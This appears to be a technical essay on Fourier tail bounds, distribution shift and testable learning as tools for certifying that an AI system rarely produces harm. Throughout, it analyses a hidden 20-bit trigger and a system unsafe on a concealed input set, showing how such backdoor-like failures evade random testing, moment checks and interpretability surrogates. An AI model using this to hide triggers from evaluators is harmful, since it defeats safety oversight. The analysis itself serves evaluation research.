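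The same calculation works at degree 4, where the polynomial is wrong on all but at most a millionth of A. At degree 5 the two bounds together are too weak to give a conclusion, but the event can still be hidden. The polynomial for the 20-bit trigger has the wrong sign through degree 9.

### When average agreement is enough

Everything above depends on the tail being small but not zero. If two functions both have degree at most d, so that neither has a tail, their agreement on average can give a guarantee on every input.

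The reason is a fact stated earlier without proof: a polynomial of degree at most d that is not zero everywhere is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^(−d) of inputs. The proof is by induction on the number of bits. Separate the terms of the polynomial q according to whether they contain the last bit:

q = r + xₙ · s,

where r and s depend only on the other bits, r has degree at most d, and s has degree at most d − 1.

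- If s is zero everywhere, then q = r, which has one bit fewer, and the claim already holds for r.
- If s is not zero everywhere, then it is nonzero on at least a fraction 2^(−(d−1)) of the settings of the other bits. At each of those settings, the two possible values of q are r + s and r − s. They differ, so at most one of them is zero. At least half of the corresponding inputs therefore have q ≠ 0, which is a fraction of at least 2^(−d) overall.

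With no bits left, q is a nonzero constant and there is nothing to prove.

Let f and g be two functions with outputs +1 and −1 and exact degree at most d. Their difference f − g is a polynomial of degree at most d, and it is nonzero exactly where they disagree. If they disagree on less than a fraction 2^(−d) of inputs, the difference is zero everywhere. For d = 3, two such functions that agree on more than seven eighths of inputs agree on all of them. The bound 2^(−d) is the best possible, since AND on d bits differs from the constant function +1 on exactly that fraction of inputs.

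Functions of exact degree at most k can also be learned with no error. O'Donnell gives an algorithm that does this from random examples, in time about n^k times a factor polynomial in n and 2^k. This is possible because the Fourier coefficients can take only certain values. Written in variables that are 0 or 1, the polynomial for (1 − f)/2 has whole-number coefficients, because they are sums and differences of zeros and ones. Converting back to the original variables divides by at most 2^k, so every Fourier coefficient of f is a whole multiple of 2^(1−k).

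For a function of degree 3, each Fourier coefficient is a multiple of ¼, so a learner who estimates a coefficient to within less than ⅛ can round to the nearest multiple and get it exactly right. Each nonzero coefficient has weight at least 1/16, so there are at most 16 to find. Rounding them recovers the whole function, including its values on rare inputs.

This guarantee is pointwise, but it needs a strong assumption. As noted earlier, a function with outputs +1 and −1 and exact degree 3 can depend on at most 12 bits, and few systems of interest are that simple. A small measured tail does not establish the assumption, because reversing such a function's output on one in every million inputs leaves a tail of at most four millionths. Rounding would then return the original function, with no sign that the reversal had been lost.

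A small tail limits how far a function can be from an exactly simple one. O'Donnell proves the best-known case, the theorem of Friedgut, Kalai and Naor. If a function with outputs +1 and −1 has weight 1 − δ at degree 1, then it agrees with a single bit or its opposite on all but a fraction of order δ of inputs. The theorem bounds the number of exceptions but does not determine which inputs they are.

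### Do exact low-degree coefficients identify the function?

The reversals above changed the low-degree coefficients by only millionths. An inspector who measured those coefficients perfectly could sometimes, in principle, detect such small changes and work out the whole function. In 1961 Chow proved that the constant and single-bit coefficients determine every linear threshold function (the sign of a degree-1 polynomial).

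AND on 20 bits is such a function, so its 21 lowest coefficients distinguish it from every other function with values between −1 and +1. To prove this, let q be the degree-1 polynomial from the previous section, which has the same sign as f on every input and is never zero. Suppose some function g with values between −1 and +1 has the same constant and single-bit coefficients as f. Then (g − f) · q averages to zero, because q contains only terms whose coefficients are the same in f and g. The product is also never positive, because g − f cannot be positive where f = +1 or negative where f = −1, and q has the sign of f. The product must therefore be zero everywhere, and since q is never zero, g = f.

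So the low-degree coefficients of the 20-bit trigger fully determine it, even though the polynomial they form is wrong on inputs that match it. Using that information would take very high precision, because moving the trigger to a different pattern of the same 20 bits only changes the signs of some coefficients, each slightly under two millionths in size.

Most functions do not allow even this. Chen (2026), in *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions*, answers a question posed by Roman Vershynin about functions of p bits whose outputs are independent fair coin flips. With high probability, when d is somewhat below p/2, another function with outputs +1 and −1 has exactly the same Fourier coefficients up to degree d. When d is somewhat above p/2, those coefficients determine the function, even among all functions with values between −1 and +1. The change happens within a window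 of width order √(p log p). For 1,000 bits, Chen's formulas place it roughly between degrees 440 and 566.

A counting argument proves the negative half. Each coefficient is a sum of 2^p signs divided by 2^p, so it has at most 2^p + 1 possible values. For 20 bits there are 21,700 coefficients up to degree 5, so there are at most about 2^434,000 possible lists of coefficients. There are 2^1,048,576 functions, so almost all of them share their list with another function. The positive half uses the argument just given for AND, with the low-degree part of f as the polynomial q. Above the threshold, this part is very likely to have the correct sign on every input.

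A function with random outputs is a poor model of a trained network and has almost no low-degree concentration, so Chen's threshold does not apply directly to functions with a small tail. The counting argument still applies. With 40 input bits, every system that is safe except on exactly 1,099,512 inputs, or one in a million, has a tail of at most four millionths above degree 3.

There are more than 10^6,500,000 such sets. Each coefficient of the indicator is now a sum of 1,099,512 signs divided by 2^40, so it has 1,099,513 possible values. There are 10,701 coefficients up to degree 3, which gives fewer than 10^65,000 possible lists of coefficients. So for all but a tiny fraction of these systems, another system has exactly the same coefficients up to degree 3 but is unsafe on a different set of inputs. An inspector who knew all these coefficients exactly could calculate the number of harmful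 inputs from the constant term, but in nearly every case could not tell which inputs they are.

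## Does the guarantee survive a change in where the inputs come from?

The averages so far weight all inputs equally. People who use a system do not choose inputs uniformly, and an attacker can send the same input every time. An input that turns up once in a million uniform draws may therefore be common in use. A small tail under one distribution supports a claim about another only if there is a limit on how much the two differ.

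### Reweighting the error

Let P be the distribution behind the tail weight (uniform, in the examples so far) and Q the distribution that supplies inputs in use. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the factor by which input x has become more common. To average any quantity under Q, one can multiply it by w and average under P. For the squared error of a polynomial p this gives

average under Q of (f − p)² = average under P of w · (f − p)².

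If w never exceeds M and the error under P is ε, the right-hand side is at most Mε. The error under Q is therefore at most Mε, and the sign of p is wrong on at most that fraction of the new inputs. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) describes a bounded density ratio as one of the standard ways to limit a shift.

Now suppose Q fixes the 20 trigger bits at −1 and leaves the rest uniform. This makes each trigger input 1,048,576 times as likely, which is the value of M. For the degree-3 polynomial, Mε is 3.995, the same as in the single-input bound. A wrong sign needs a squared error of only 1, so the bound doesn't rule out a wrong sign on every input from Q, and the polynomial does have the wrong sign on all of them. If an attacker sends one fixed input of n bits, M is 2ⁿ, which gives the single-input bound again.

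The largest ratio can also come from an input too rare to matter. Suppose a system has 1,000 independent conditions, each of which holds 50% of the time under P and 51% under Q. The ratio w lies between ½ and 2 on most inputs, but it is 1.02^1000, about 400 million, on the input where all 1,000 conditions hold.

A second bound is less sensitive to such extremes. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (w − 1)² under P, which equals the average of w² minus 1. Let B be the set of inputs on which the sign of p is wrong. Its probability under Q is the average under P of w times the indicator of B, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

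Q(B) ≤ √((1 + χ²) · P(B)) ≤ √((1 + χ²) · ε).

In the 1,000-bit example, 1 + χ² is only about 1.49. With a tail of 3.8 millionths, the chi-squared bound allows wrong signs on at most 0.24% of inputs. The density-ratio bound, Mε, is about 1,500, which is uninformative because a fraction of inputs can't exceed 1. When M is small, however, the square root in the chi-squared bound makes it weaker than the density-ratio bound. The table applies both bounds to the 20-bit trigger and its degree-3 polynomial when the named conditions are independent but more common than before.

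| How often each named condition holds | M | 1 + χ² | Limit on wrong signs from M | Limit from χ² | Actual share of wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38 | 2.2 | 0.015% | 0.29% | 0.0037% |
| 75% | 3,325 | 87 | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.32% |
| 90% | 127,482 | 19,810 | 49% | 27% | 12% |
| 100% | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | none | none | 100% |

Raising the probability of each condition from 50% to 90% makes the trigger more than 100,000 times as likely.

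### Checking a few bits at a time

Both bounds require knowledge of Q that we can't realistically get from samples, because there are 2ⁿ inputs and most will never appear in a sample. The low-degree moments of Q, which are the averages of products of a few bits, are much easier to estimate. This raises the question of whether a low-degree approximation stays accurate whenever these moments match those of P.

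The simplest case is a k-wise independent distribution on n bits, meaning that any k of the bits, taken alone, are uniform and independent. Every product of 1 to k bits then averages to zero, as it does under the uniform distribution, so every polynomial of degree at most k has the same average under both distributions.

The hope fails because the error of an approximation is not itself a low-degree polynomial. When f has outputs +1 and −1,

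(f − p)² = 1 − 2fp + p².

If p has degree d, then p² has degree at most 2d, so its average stays the same under any 2d-wise independent Q. But the middle term contains f, which has high-degree terms, and k-wise independence does not control their averages.

A k-wise independent distribution can be concentrated on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For 1,024 bits and k = 10, one such distribution comes from a random polynomial of degree at most 9 over a finite field with 1,024 elements. The polynomial's values at any ten points are independent and uniform, so keeping one bit from its value at each of the 1,024 points gives a 10-wise independent input. Choosing the polynomial's ten coefficients takes 100 random bits, so at most 2^100 of the 2^1024 possible inputs can occur.

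This procedure can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^1,024 inputs. Suppose a system is unsafe on exactly those inputs. Under the uniform distribution, the probability of harm is below 10^(−278), and the tail weight is at most four times that probability. Under Q, every input is harmful, even though all moments up to degree 10 match those of the uniform distribution.

In *Poly logarithmic independence fools bounded depth boolean circuits*, Mark Braverman calls an average-case approximation of this kind "inherently useless" for controlling behavior on samples from Q.

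### Polynomials above and below the function

The repair is to ask for two polynomials instead of one. Sandwiching polynomials for f are polynomials ℓ and u, of degree at most k, with ℓ ≤ f ≤ u on every input and a small average gap u − ℓ under P. Call that average gap γ. If Q is k-wise independent and P is uniform, then

average of f under Q ≤ average of u under Q = average of u under P ≤ average of f under P + γ.

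The first step holds for any Q because u is at least f on every input. The second holds because u has low degree. The third holds because u exceeds f by at most u − ℓ. The same argument with ℓ gives the matching lower bound, so the average of f changes by at most γ. Complexity theorists say that k-wise independence "fools" f.

Let T be the indicator of the 20-bit trigger. T is never above the indicator of any 10 of its 20 conditions, because the trigger requires all 20. The indicator of 10 conditions is the product of 10 factors (1 − xᵢ)/2, so it has degree 10, and its uniform average is 2^(−10). Its average is the same under any distribution whose bits are 10-wise independent, so such a distribution meets the trigger with probability at most 2^(−10), or one in 1,024.

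Another polynomial of the same degree gives a tighter limit. It starts with the sum of the products x(S) over all sets S of at most five named bits, with a minus sign when S has an odd number of bits. The sum has 21,700 terms, each equal to +1 on the trigger. Dividing the sum by 21,700 and squaring the result gives a polynomial that equals 1 on the trigger and is never negative. By Parseval's identity, its average is 1/21,700, which is the new limit on the probability of the trigger.

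Lowering the limit to one in a million requires checking all 20 bits together, because a distribution can be 19-wise independent and still give the trigger twice its usual probability. An example is the uniform distribution on patterns in which an even number of the named conditions hold.

Real samples never match the moments exactly. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) states a version of the guarantee that allows each average to be off by up to δ. This adds an error of at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of the nonconstant coefficients of the upper or lower polynomial. For the indicator that all 10 conditions hold, that sum is just under 1, so the trigger has probability at most 2^(−10) + δ.

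Fixing all 20 bits is consistent with all of this, because the resulting distribution isn't even 1-wise independent. Each of those bits always equals −1, so checking single-bit averages would reveal the change.

*Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010) extends the argument from uniform inputs to independent variables with other distributions, by replacing polynomials with sums of functions that each depend on at most k variables. This matters for features that are active far less than half the time.

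*Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces* (2009) notes that sandwiching polynomials are also necessary for k-wise independence to fool a function. Finding the k-wise independent distribution that gives f its highest average is a linear program, and its dual is finding the upper polynomial with the lowest average. The system that was unsafe on 2^100 inputs has no sandwiching polynomials of degree 10, because any upper polynomial of that degree for its harm indicator averages at least 1 under Q, and hence also under P, where the true probability of harm is almost zero.

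### From cheap randomness to distribution shift

Sandwiching polynomials come from the study of pseudorandomness, which examines when an algorithm that needs random bits will behave the same on less random ones. In 1990 Linial and Nisan conjectured that k-wise independence fools every small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers, where k need only grow as a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. Bazzi proved this in 2007 for the simplest interesting case, an OR of ANDs, and Braverman proved it for all such circuits in *Poly-logarithmic independence fools AC0 circuits* (2009).

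Braverman's proof combines two approximations, neither of which is enough alone. The low-degree part is close to the circuit on average under P but may be far off on inputs from Q. A construction by Razborov and Smolensky gives a polynomial that equals the circuit on nearly all inputs from both distributions, but its value may be enormous on the exceptions. Braverman shows that another small circuit can detect those exceptions. He uses the low-degree approximation of that circuit to shrink the Razborov-Smolensky polynomial where it is wrong. The proof therefore still uses average-case approximation, but only alongside a polynomial chosen with Q in mind.

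Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, turned the idea into a learning algorithm. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q. It must either reject or output a classifier, under two conditions. If it accepts, the classifier must have low error under Q, with high probability (soundness). If Q equals P, it must accept with high probability (completeness). The definition puts no restriction on Q. The algorithm has three steps:

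1. From the unlabelled examples, estimate the average under Q of every product of at most 2k inputs.
2. Reject if any estimate differs from its value under P by more than a set tolerance.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree at most k to the labelled examples by least squares, and output its sign.

The proof gets around the obstacle in the previous subsection by never comparing f directly across the two distributions. It needs sandwiching polynomials whose *squared* gap has a small average γ. Write ‖g‖ for the root-mean-square size of a function g. For the fitted polynomial p, the triangle inequality under Q gives

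‖f − p‖ ≤ ‖f − ℓ‖ + ‖ℓ − p‖ ≤ ‖u − ℓ‖ + ‖ℓ − p‖.

The last two quantities involve only polynomials of degree at most k, whose squares have degree at most 2k. If the moments match exactly, both quantities are therefore the same under Q as under P. Under P, the first is at most √γ, and the second is at most √γ plus the root-mean-square error of p. If p is the low-degree part of f, its squared error under P is at most γ, because no polynomial of degree at most k has a smaller error. Its squared error under Q is then at most 9γ.

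For some functions, sandwiching needs only a slightly higher degree than ordinary approximation. A decision tree can be sandwiched by cutting it off at depth k and replacing everything below the cut with +1 for the upper polynomial and −1 for the lower one. If the tree has s leaves, a uniform input reaches the cut with probability at most s · 2^(−k), and the squared gap between the two polynomials there is 4. For a tree with a thousand leaves, depth 19 is enough for an average squared gap of 1%, while degree 17 is enough for a tail of 1%. The 20-bit trigger is a tree with 21 leaves that checks one condition after another, and cutting it at depth 10 gives the bound from 10 conditions.

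### What acceptance certifies

Low error is guaranteed only if some function in the class under study (decision trees of a certain size, for example) fits both the training and test labels well. Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single function in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that an accepted classifier has error at most 32λ + ε under Q, where ε is now the accuracy the user asks for. If the true function belongs to the class and generates all the labels, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is unknown, because the learner never sees a label from Q.

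They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a dependence on λ. Suppose Q equals P, but every test label is the opposite of the training label. The learner receives the same data as it would if the labels agreed, so it must accept, and it will be wrong on almost all test inputs. Here λ is 1, so the certificate guarantees nothing.

The 1,024-bit system with a hidden set of 2^100 unsafe inputs does the same thing without changing any labelling rule. A decision tree of depth at most 10 outputs −1 equally often under both distributions, because its indicator of "unsafe" has degree at most 10. Its errors under the two distributions therefore add up to almost exactly 1. A test of moments up to degree 10 accepts, and a learner that outputs "always safe" is wrong on every test input. This contradicts no theorem, because the system isn't in the class, but the test doesn't detect that the system is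 outside it.

Even for functions in the class, the test can require an impractical number of examples. With 100 inputs, k = 3, coefficients no larger than 1 and a target error of 10%, the tolerance in the proof is 10^(−27). Estimating an average that precisely by ordinary sampling would take roughly 10^54 examples. Some classes have no efficient test. One example is the class of monotone functions, whose output never decreases when an input increases. For monotone functions on n bits, any algorithm of this kind needs at least 2^(0.04n) examples from one of the two distributions, while ordinary learning without a shift takes time that is exponential only in about √n.

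Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid the squared gap by testing the classifier h as well as the inputs. They compare the averages of h(x) · x(S) under P and Q for small S. These averages are called Chow parameters, after the Chow whose 1961 theorem concerned the constant and single-bit coefficients. The test needs no labels from Q because h is known.

To see why it works, note that f is at least ℓ where h = +1 and at most u where h = −1. On every input,

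h · f ≥ ½(1 + h) · ℓ − ½(1 − h) · u.

The averages that the test compares determine the average of the right-hand side, so if they match, the right-hand side has the same average under P and Q. Under P, that average is within γ of the average of h · f, where γ is again the plain average gap. The error rate of h is (1 − the average of h · f)/2, so it rises by at most γ/2 from P to Q. For circuits with a fixed number of layers, the best known degrees for a small average gap are exponentially lower than for a small squared gap.

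### Rejecting single inputs

Moment matching is not very practical because, as Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, it can reject a whole test set whose distribution is almost identical to P. They replace it with a one-sided condition: for every polynomial q of degree at most k, the average of q² under Q must be at most a fixed multiple of its average under P. This is the density-ratio condition, required only for squares of low-degree polynomials instead of at every input.

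If some q violates the condition, the inputs on which q² is very large are mostly ones P would rarely produce. The algorithm discards those inputs and checks again. This gives a rule for abstaining on individual inputs, as in PQ learning, where the learner must rarely be wrong on test inputs it accepts and rarely reject inputs from P.

The filter of Goel and colleagues needs a small squared gap. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small average gap is enough. The algorithm first learns a classifier from the training data. It then looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average over the inputs the classifier labels +1 (or over those it labels −1) is much larger on the test set than on the training set. It rejects the inputs where that polynomial is largest in absolute value and repeats the search. Each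 round removes much more of the test distribution than of the training distribution.

Suppose half of the test inputs contain the 20-bit trigger, the other half are uniform, and the classifier labels every input safe. The indicator that 10 chosen trigger conditions all hold averages just over ½ on the test set and 1/1,024 in training. Rejecting the inputs where those conditions hold would remove every trigger input and about 0.1% of ordinary ones. The filter can do this without examples of harm if the test set has a large enough excess of unusual inputs. If only one test input in a million contained the trigger, there would be no excess to detect, and the permitted error would normally be large enough to cover the failure.

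The theorem assumes that the training inputs follow a fixed distribution under which low-degree polynomials rarely exceed their typical size by much. This property, called hypercontractivity, holds for independent bits and Gaussian inputs. The theorem also assumes that the function class has low-degree sandwiching polynomials. For an OR of s ANDs on n uniform bits, with constant error and rejection rates, the running time falls from about n^(√s) to n^(O(log² s)).

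### Functions of several halfspaces

The degree of the sandwiching polynomials determines how much computation all these methods need. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, sharply lower the degree for functions that depend only on which side of each of m hyperplanes an input lies. For Gaussian inputs and a gap of 0.1, it falls from exponential in m to about m⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors.

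The construction first replaces the jump at the function's boundary with a gradual slope, placed slightly outside the boundary for the upper function and slightly inside for the lower one. Polynomials approximate these smooth functions well within a large ball. Outside the ball, a second polynomial, tiny near the center and huge far away, keeps the upper approximation above the original function and the lower one below it.

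The theorem assumes that the function depends on only a few directions in the input space, that few inputs lie close to its boundary, and that the probability of extreme inputs falls faster than exponentially.

The result covers neural networks whose first layer has m on/off neurons, because such a network is a function of m halfspaces whatever its later layers compute. But for a thousand neurons, the m⁵ in the degree bound is 10^15, and the learning algorithms' running time is exponential in the degree. For Gaussian inputs, the bound also grows as roughly the fourth power of one over the average gap, so reducing the gap from 0.1 to one in a million would multiply the bound by 10^20.

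All of these theorems cover function classes such as decision trees, small circuits and halfspaces, under simple input distributions. None of these papers applies its method to a language model. To use one, an evaluator would need a reason to believe that the model has low-degree sandwiching polynomials, and random testing cannot provide that reason. A system that is always safe has perfect sandwiching polynomials of degree 0, while the system with 2^100 hidden unsafe inputs has no useful ones up to degree 10. An evaluator could not distinguish the two systems with any realistic number of uniform samples.

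## How small a tail would a safety claim need, and could anyone measure it?

How small the tail must be depends on whether a developer wants to claim that harm is low on average, occurs less often than some stated rate, or never occurs.

### Average, rate and never

Suppose a grader gives each output a harm score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (severe). The average score is the constant coefficient of the score's Fourier expansion, so a claim about average harm requires a good estimate of that coefficient, not a small tail, as long as the claim concerns the same input distribution as the expansion. With 10,000 random samples, the estimate is within 0.014 of the true value with 95% confidence. The mean squared error ε matters only if someone takes the average from a fitted polynomial instead. That average can differ from the true one by up to √ε, which is 0.1 when ε is 0.01.

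But low average harm is a weak claim, because an average score of 0.001 could mean trivial harm on every input or severe harm on one input in a thousand.

A claim about the rate of harm uses a yes/no verdict, +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. Suppose an inspector establishes that the verdict's low-degree part is positive on every input. Its sign is then wrong only on the harmful inputs. If the tail is ε, the sign is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so the rate of harm is at most ε. By this bound, the developer needs a tail of at most one millionth to claim at most one harmful output per million inputs. If the low-degree part stays very close to +1, each harmful input has a squared error of nearly 4, so a tail of almost four millionths is enough.

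The earlier single-input bound rules out harm entirely only if the tail is smaller than one divided by the number of possible inputs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5000 forms, so if all are equally likely, the tail would have to be below 10^(−5000). An L2 bound can in principle show that harm never occurs, but no realistic bound is nearly small enough.

The required failure rate depends on how much people use the system. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them sent one request a week, a failure on one request in a million would happen about 1,200 times a week, or more than 60,000 times a year. Many users presumably send far more than that, so the real number would be higher. Even at one request per user per week, the failure rate would have to be below about 1.6 × 10^(−11) for the developer to expect at most one failure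 a year.

### What a test without failures can establish

If the true failure rate is r, the chance that m independent random requests all pass is (1 − r)^m, which is close to e^(−rm) when r is small. At r = 3/m this chance is about 5%. A test of m requests with no failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/m. After 10,000 passing requests, the rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean 360,000 failures a week at 1.2 billion weekly requests.

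| Failures at 1.2 billion requests a week | Failure rate | Clean random tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million a week | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,200 a week | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 a week | 1 in 1.2 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 1 a year | 1 in 62 billion | 187 billion |

To show that failures happen at most once a year, an evaluator would have to test about three times as many requests as all users send in a year. The test requests would also have to come from the same distribution as the real ones.

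Measuring the tail weight instead of counting failures also requires samples. With 10,000 uniform samples from the system with the 20-bit trigger, there is a 99% chance that none contains the trigger. The outputs are then identical to those of a system that is always safe, so any coefficient or error calculated from them is the same for both systems. Even with the exact degree-3 part, an evaluator would typically measure a squared error of about 5 billionths, nearly 800 times smaller than the true value of 3.8 millionths. In the remaining 1% of cases, the sample contains the trigger, usually once, and the measured error is about 100 times too high.

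A tail of ε can be concentrated almost entirely on a fraction ε/4 of the inputs. A random sample needs about 12/ε inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For a tail of one millionth, that is about 12 million inputs.

Ordinary testing, in which evaluators sample prompts and count harmful responses, has the same limit. Getting below it requires more information than pass-or-fail results on random prompts provide, and some methods described later use such information.

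### Tails measured in language models

*SPEX* and *ProxySPEX* seem to come closest to measuring a tail in real language models. Both expand the model's output on a single input as a function of which parts of that input are hidden. Each bit records whether the model sees a particular part, such as a word or a sentence, or a placeholder instead. For film reviews, the output is a small classifier's score for "positive". For question answering, it is how likely the model still is to produce the answer it gave to the full input.

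Neither method computes all 2ⁿ coefficients. *SPEX* chooses masks whose outputs reveal sums of coefficients, with a large group of terms in each sum. If only a few terms matter, many groups contain just one large coefficient. The next step is to find out which term it belongs to:

- Shifting the masks either flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which words its term contains. A series of shifts therefore gives each term its own pattern of signs.
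- The shifts come from an error-correcting code, like those that recover a message from a noisy channel. A decoder uses the signs to work out which words are in the large term.
- The algorithm subtracts that term from the other sums that contain it, which may expose further large terms, and repeats.

The decoder treats small coefficients as noise, which would include a million coefficients of two millionths each, like those of the 20-bit trigger. In the experiments, the large terms usually involved fewer than five parts of the input, and the code allowed for roughly five.

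*ProxySPEX* instead fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs under uniformly random masks. Gradient-boosted trees are sums of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. *ProxySPEX* then converts the trees into a Fourier expansion and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the fuller expansion, and the method needed roughly a tenth as many model calls as its predecessor. *ProxySPEX* does less well when interactions are sparse but not hierarchical. In one simulation, the function contained ten five-way interactions with no smaller ones inside them, and the trees fit it poorly.

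To check its surrogate, *SPEX* used 10,000 fresh random masks per input and reported the average R². It did the same for ordinary polynomials of fixed degree where there were few enough terms to fit. Subtracting each R² from 1 gives the unexplained share of the variance:

| Task and input length | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Sparse surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 16% | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
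| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 25% | 7% | 2% | – | 3% |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 41% | – | – | – | 29% |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 62% | 37% | 23% | 16% | 13% |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 47% | – | – | – | 37% |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 71% | 47% | – | – | 42% |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 56% | – | – | – | 52% |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting and sorting. The model for both was a version of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

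The columns for degrees 1 to 4 are close to direct measurements of the tail above each degree, as a share of the variance. If anything, they are slightly too high, because a polynomial fitted to samples is never quite the best one. The last column also includes small low-degree terms that the surrogate leaves out, but it is still an upper limit on the tail above the surrogate's highest degree, because no polynomial of that degree has a smaller error than the low-degree part.

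These shares are much too large for a claim about rare failures. If the output were an evenly split safe/unsafe verdict, its variance would be 1 and the unexplained share would be ε. A share of 29% would allow the verdict to be reversed on more than 7% of masks. Even the entries of 0% come from an R² rounded to 1.00, so the tail could be as large as 0.5%, which would allow a reversal on one mask in 800. A claim of one failure in a million would need an R² of at least 0.999996.

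The tests could not confirm a score that high anyway. Even if 10,000 test masks showed no serious errors, such errors could still occur on 0.03% of masks. With 1,000 test masks per input, as in *ProxySPEX*, they could occur on 0.3%.

R² also depends on how the masks are chosen. A uniformly random mask hides about half of the input, so for a 300-word review it almost always hides between 120 and 180 words. The full review that someone actually wrote is one of 2^300 patterns and has no noticeable effect on R². SHAP, a popular method that scores words individually, gives extra weight to masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything. On the longest reviews, *SPEX* reports an R² of about −17 for SHAP under uniform masks, far worse than a constant prediction.

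### Has later work measured smaller tails?

Newer methods estimate interactions faster but have not measured tails anywhere near a millionth. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, also fit boosted trees to masked outputs. They calculate the interactions in the trees much faster than through a Fourier expansion, and can add a correction based on the trees' errors on the sampled masks. The correction helps most with fewer than 30 features, because its variance grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the interactions.

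Across 54 datasets, the method had lower error than *ProxySPEX*. Error here is the total squared error in the estimated interactions, divided by the total of the squared true interactions. Large interactions dominate this ratio, so a method could score very well and still miss many tiny ones entirely.

In some tests with up to 25 features, Thies and colleagues obtained the true interactions by running the model on every mask, or about 34 million masks for 25 features. The 3/m limit doesn't apply to such a test, because it covers every mask. But each additional feature doubles the number of masks, so 50 features would require about 10^15.

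Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, varied the content of prompts instead of masking them. Their prompts have slots, such as the 20 sentences of a story, and each slot has several possible fillings, such as paraphrases. For each combination of prompt type, question and model, they recorded the log-odds between two answers on 12,000 random prompts. They fitted an additive function, in which each filling contributes a fixed amount whatever the other slots contain. Such a function is the counterpart of a degree-1 polynomial for slots with more than two options.

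On held-out prompts, the additive function's R² ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.99, with a median of about 0.75. In a typical case, fitting errors and interactions between slots therefore account for about a quarter of the variance. A story with 20 sentences and 10 paraphrases of each has 10^20 versions, so a sample of 12,000 leaves nearly all of them untested.

An inspector would still have to interpret the surrogate, even if its tail were tiny. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that *SPEX* predicts more accurately than methods that score each word separately, but finds that complex interactions between words remain hard for researchers to interpret. It also questions the comparison with human annotations, because the annotators marked relevant passages but not the interactions between them.

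### The choice of output

The evaluator's choice of output to expand can matter more than the degree of the polynomial. Take a harm indicator that is 1 on one input in a million and 0 otherwise. The constant function 0 approximates it with a mean squared error of only one millionth, but the R² is zero, because the indicator's variance is also about one millionth and a constant explains none of it. By the level-k inequality, the best polynomial of degree 3 could raise the R² to at most 1.6%, so any normalized score reported for this indicator would be very poor.

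Missing the same harm barely lowers R² when the harm is part of an output that varies for other reasons. In the earlier majority vote with an override, for example, the degree-3 part had an R² of about 0.999998. An evaluator who cares about a rare harm should therefore score it separately and report R² as well as absolute error.

This only works if the sample contains some harmful outputs. If it contains none, the measured variance of the indicator and the error of the constant function are both zero, so R² is undefined because computing it means dividing zero by zero.

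The measured output can also omit the harm. In the question-answering experiments, the recorded number depends on how likely the model is to repeat its original answer. Two masks that make that answer equally unlikely get the same value, so no analysis of the resulting function, at any degree, could distinguish them, even if the model politely declines under one and writes something dangerous under the other.

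The same problem can arise when the bits are parts of the model. *ProxySPEX* switched attention heads (which move information between positions in the text) on and off in Llama 3.1 and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 history questions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used a degree-1 method to search for the heads that matter for arithmetic. With 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads, it did about as well as *ProxySPEX* with 500 evaluations over 96 heads. Accuracy is a sensible output for locating a skill, but it is an average over the question set, so harmful behavior on a prompt outside that set has no effect on any coefficient.

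### Fixing the right bits

A rare failure becomes easy to find if the evaluator restricts the inputs to the right subcube, by fixing some bits and letting the others vary. Fixing all 20 of the trigger's named bits at −1 makes the system always output −1, so a single test reveals the problem. Fixing only ten of them at −1 makes the trigger appear in one input in 1,024, which reduces the number of random tests needed to find it from about three million to about 3,000.

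Knowing which bits to fix is difficult. If the system has 1,000 input bits, there are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 of them. The probability that ten bits chosen at random all belong to the 20-bit trigger is less than one in 10^18.

Fixing bits at random doesn't help on average either. Suppose the evaluator fixes each bit with probability one half and gives it a random value. Each named bit then has a one in four chance of being fixed to the wrong value, which makes the trigger impossible. The chance that none of the 20 named bits is wrong is only 0.3%. In those cases the trigger becomes about 315 times as likely on average, which exactly offsets the cases where it is impossible.

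An evaluator who already has an input that fails can find the trigger by flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the output becomes safe. Only flipping one of the 20 named bits makes it safe, so 1,000 tests identify the whole trigger.

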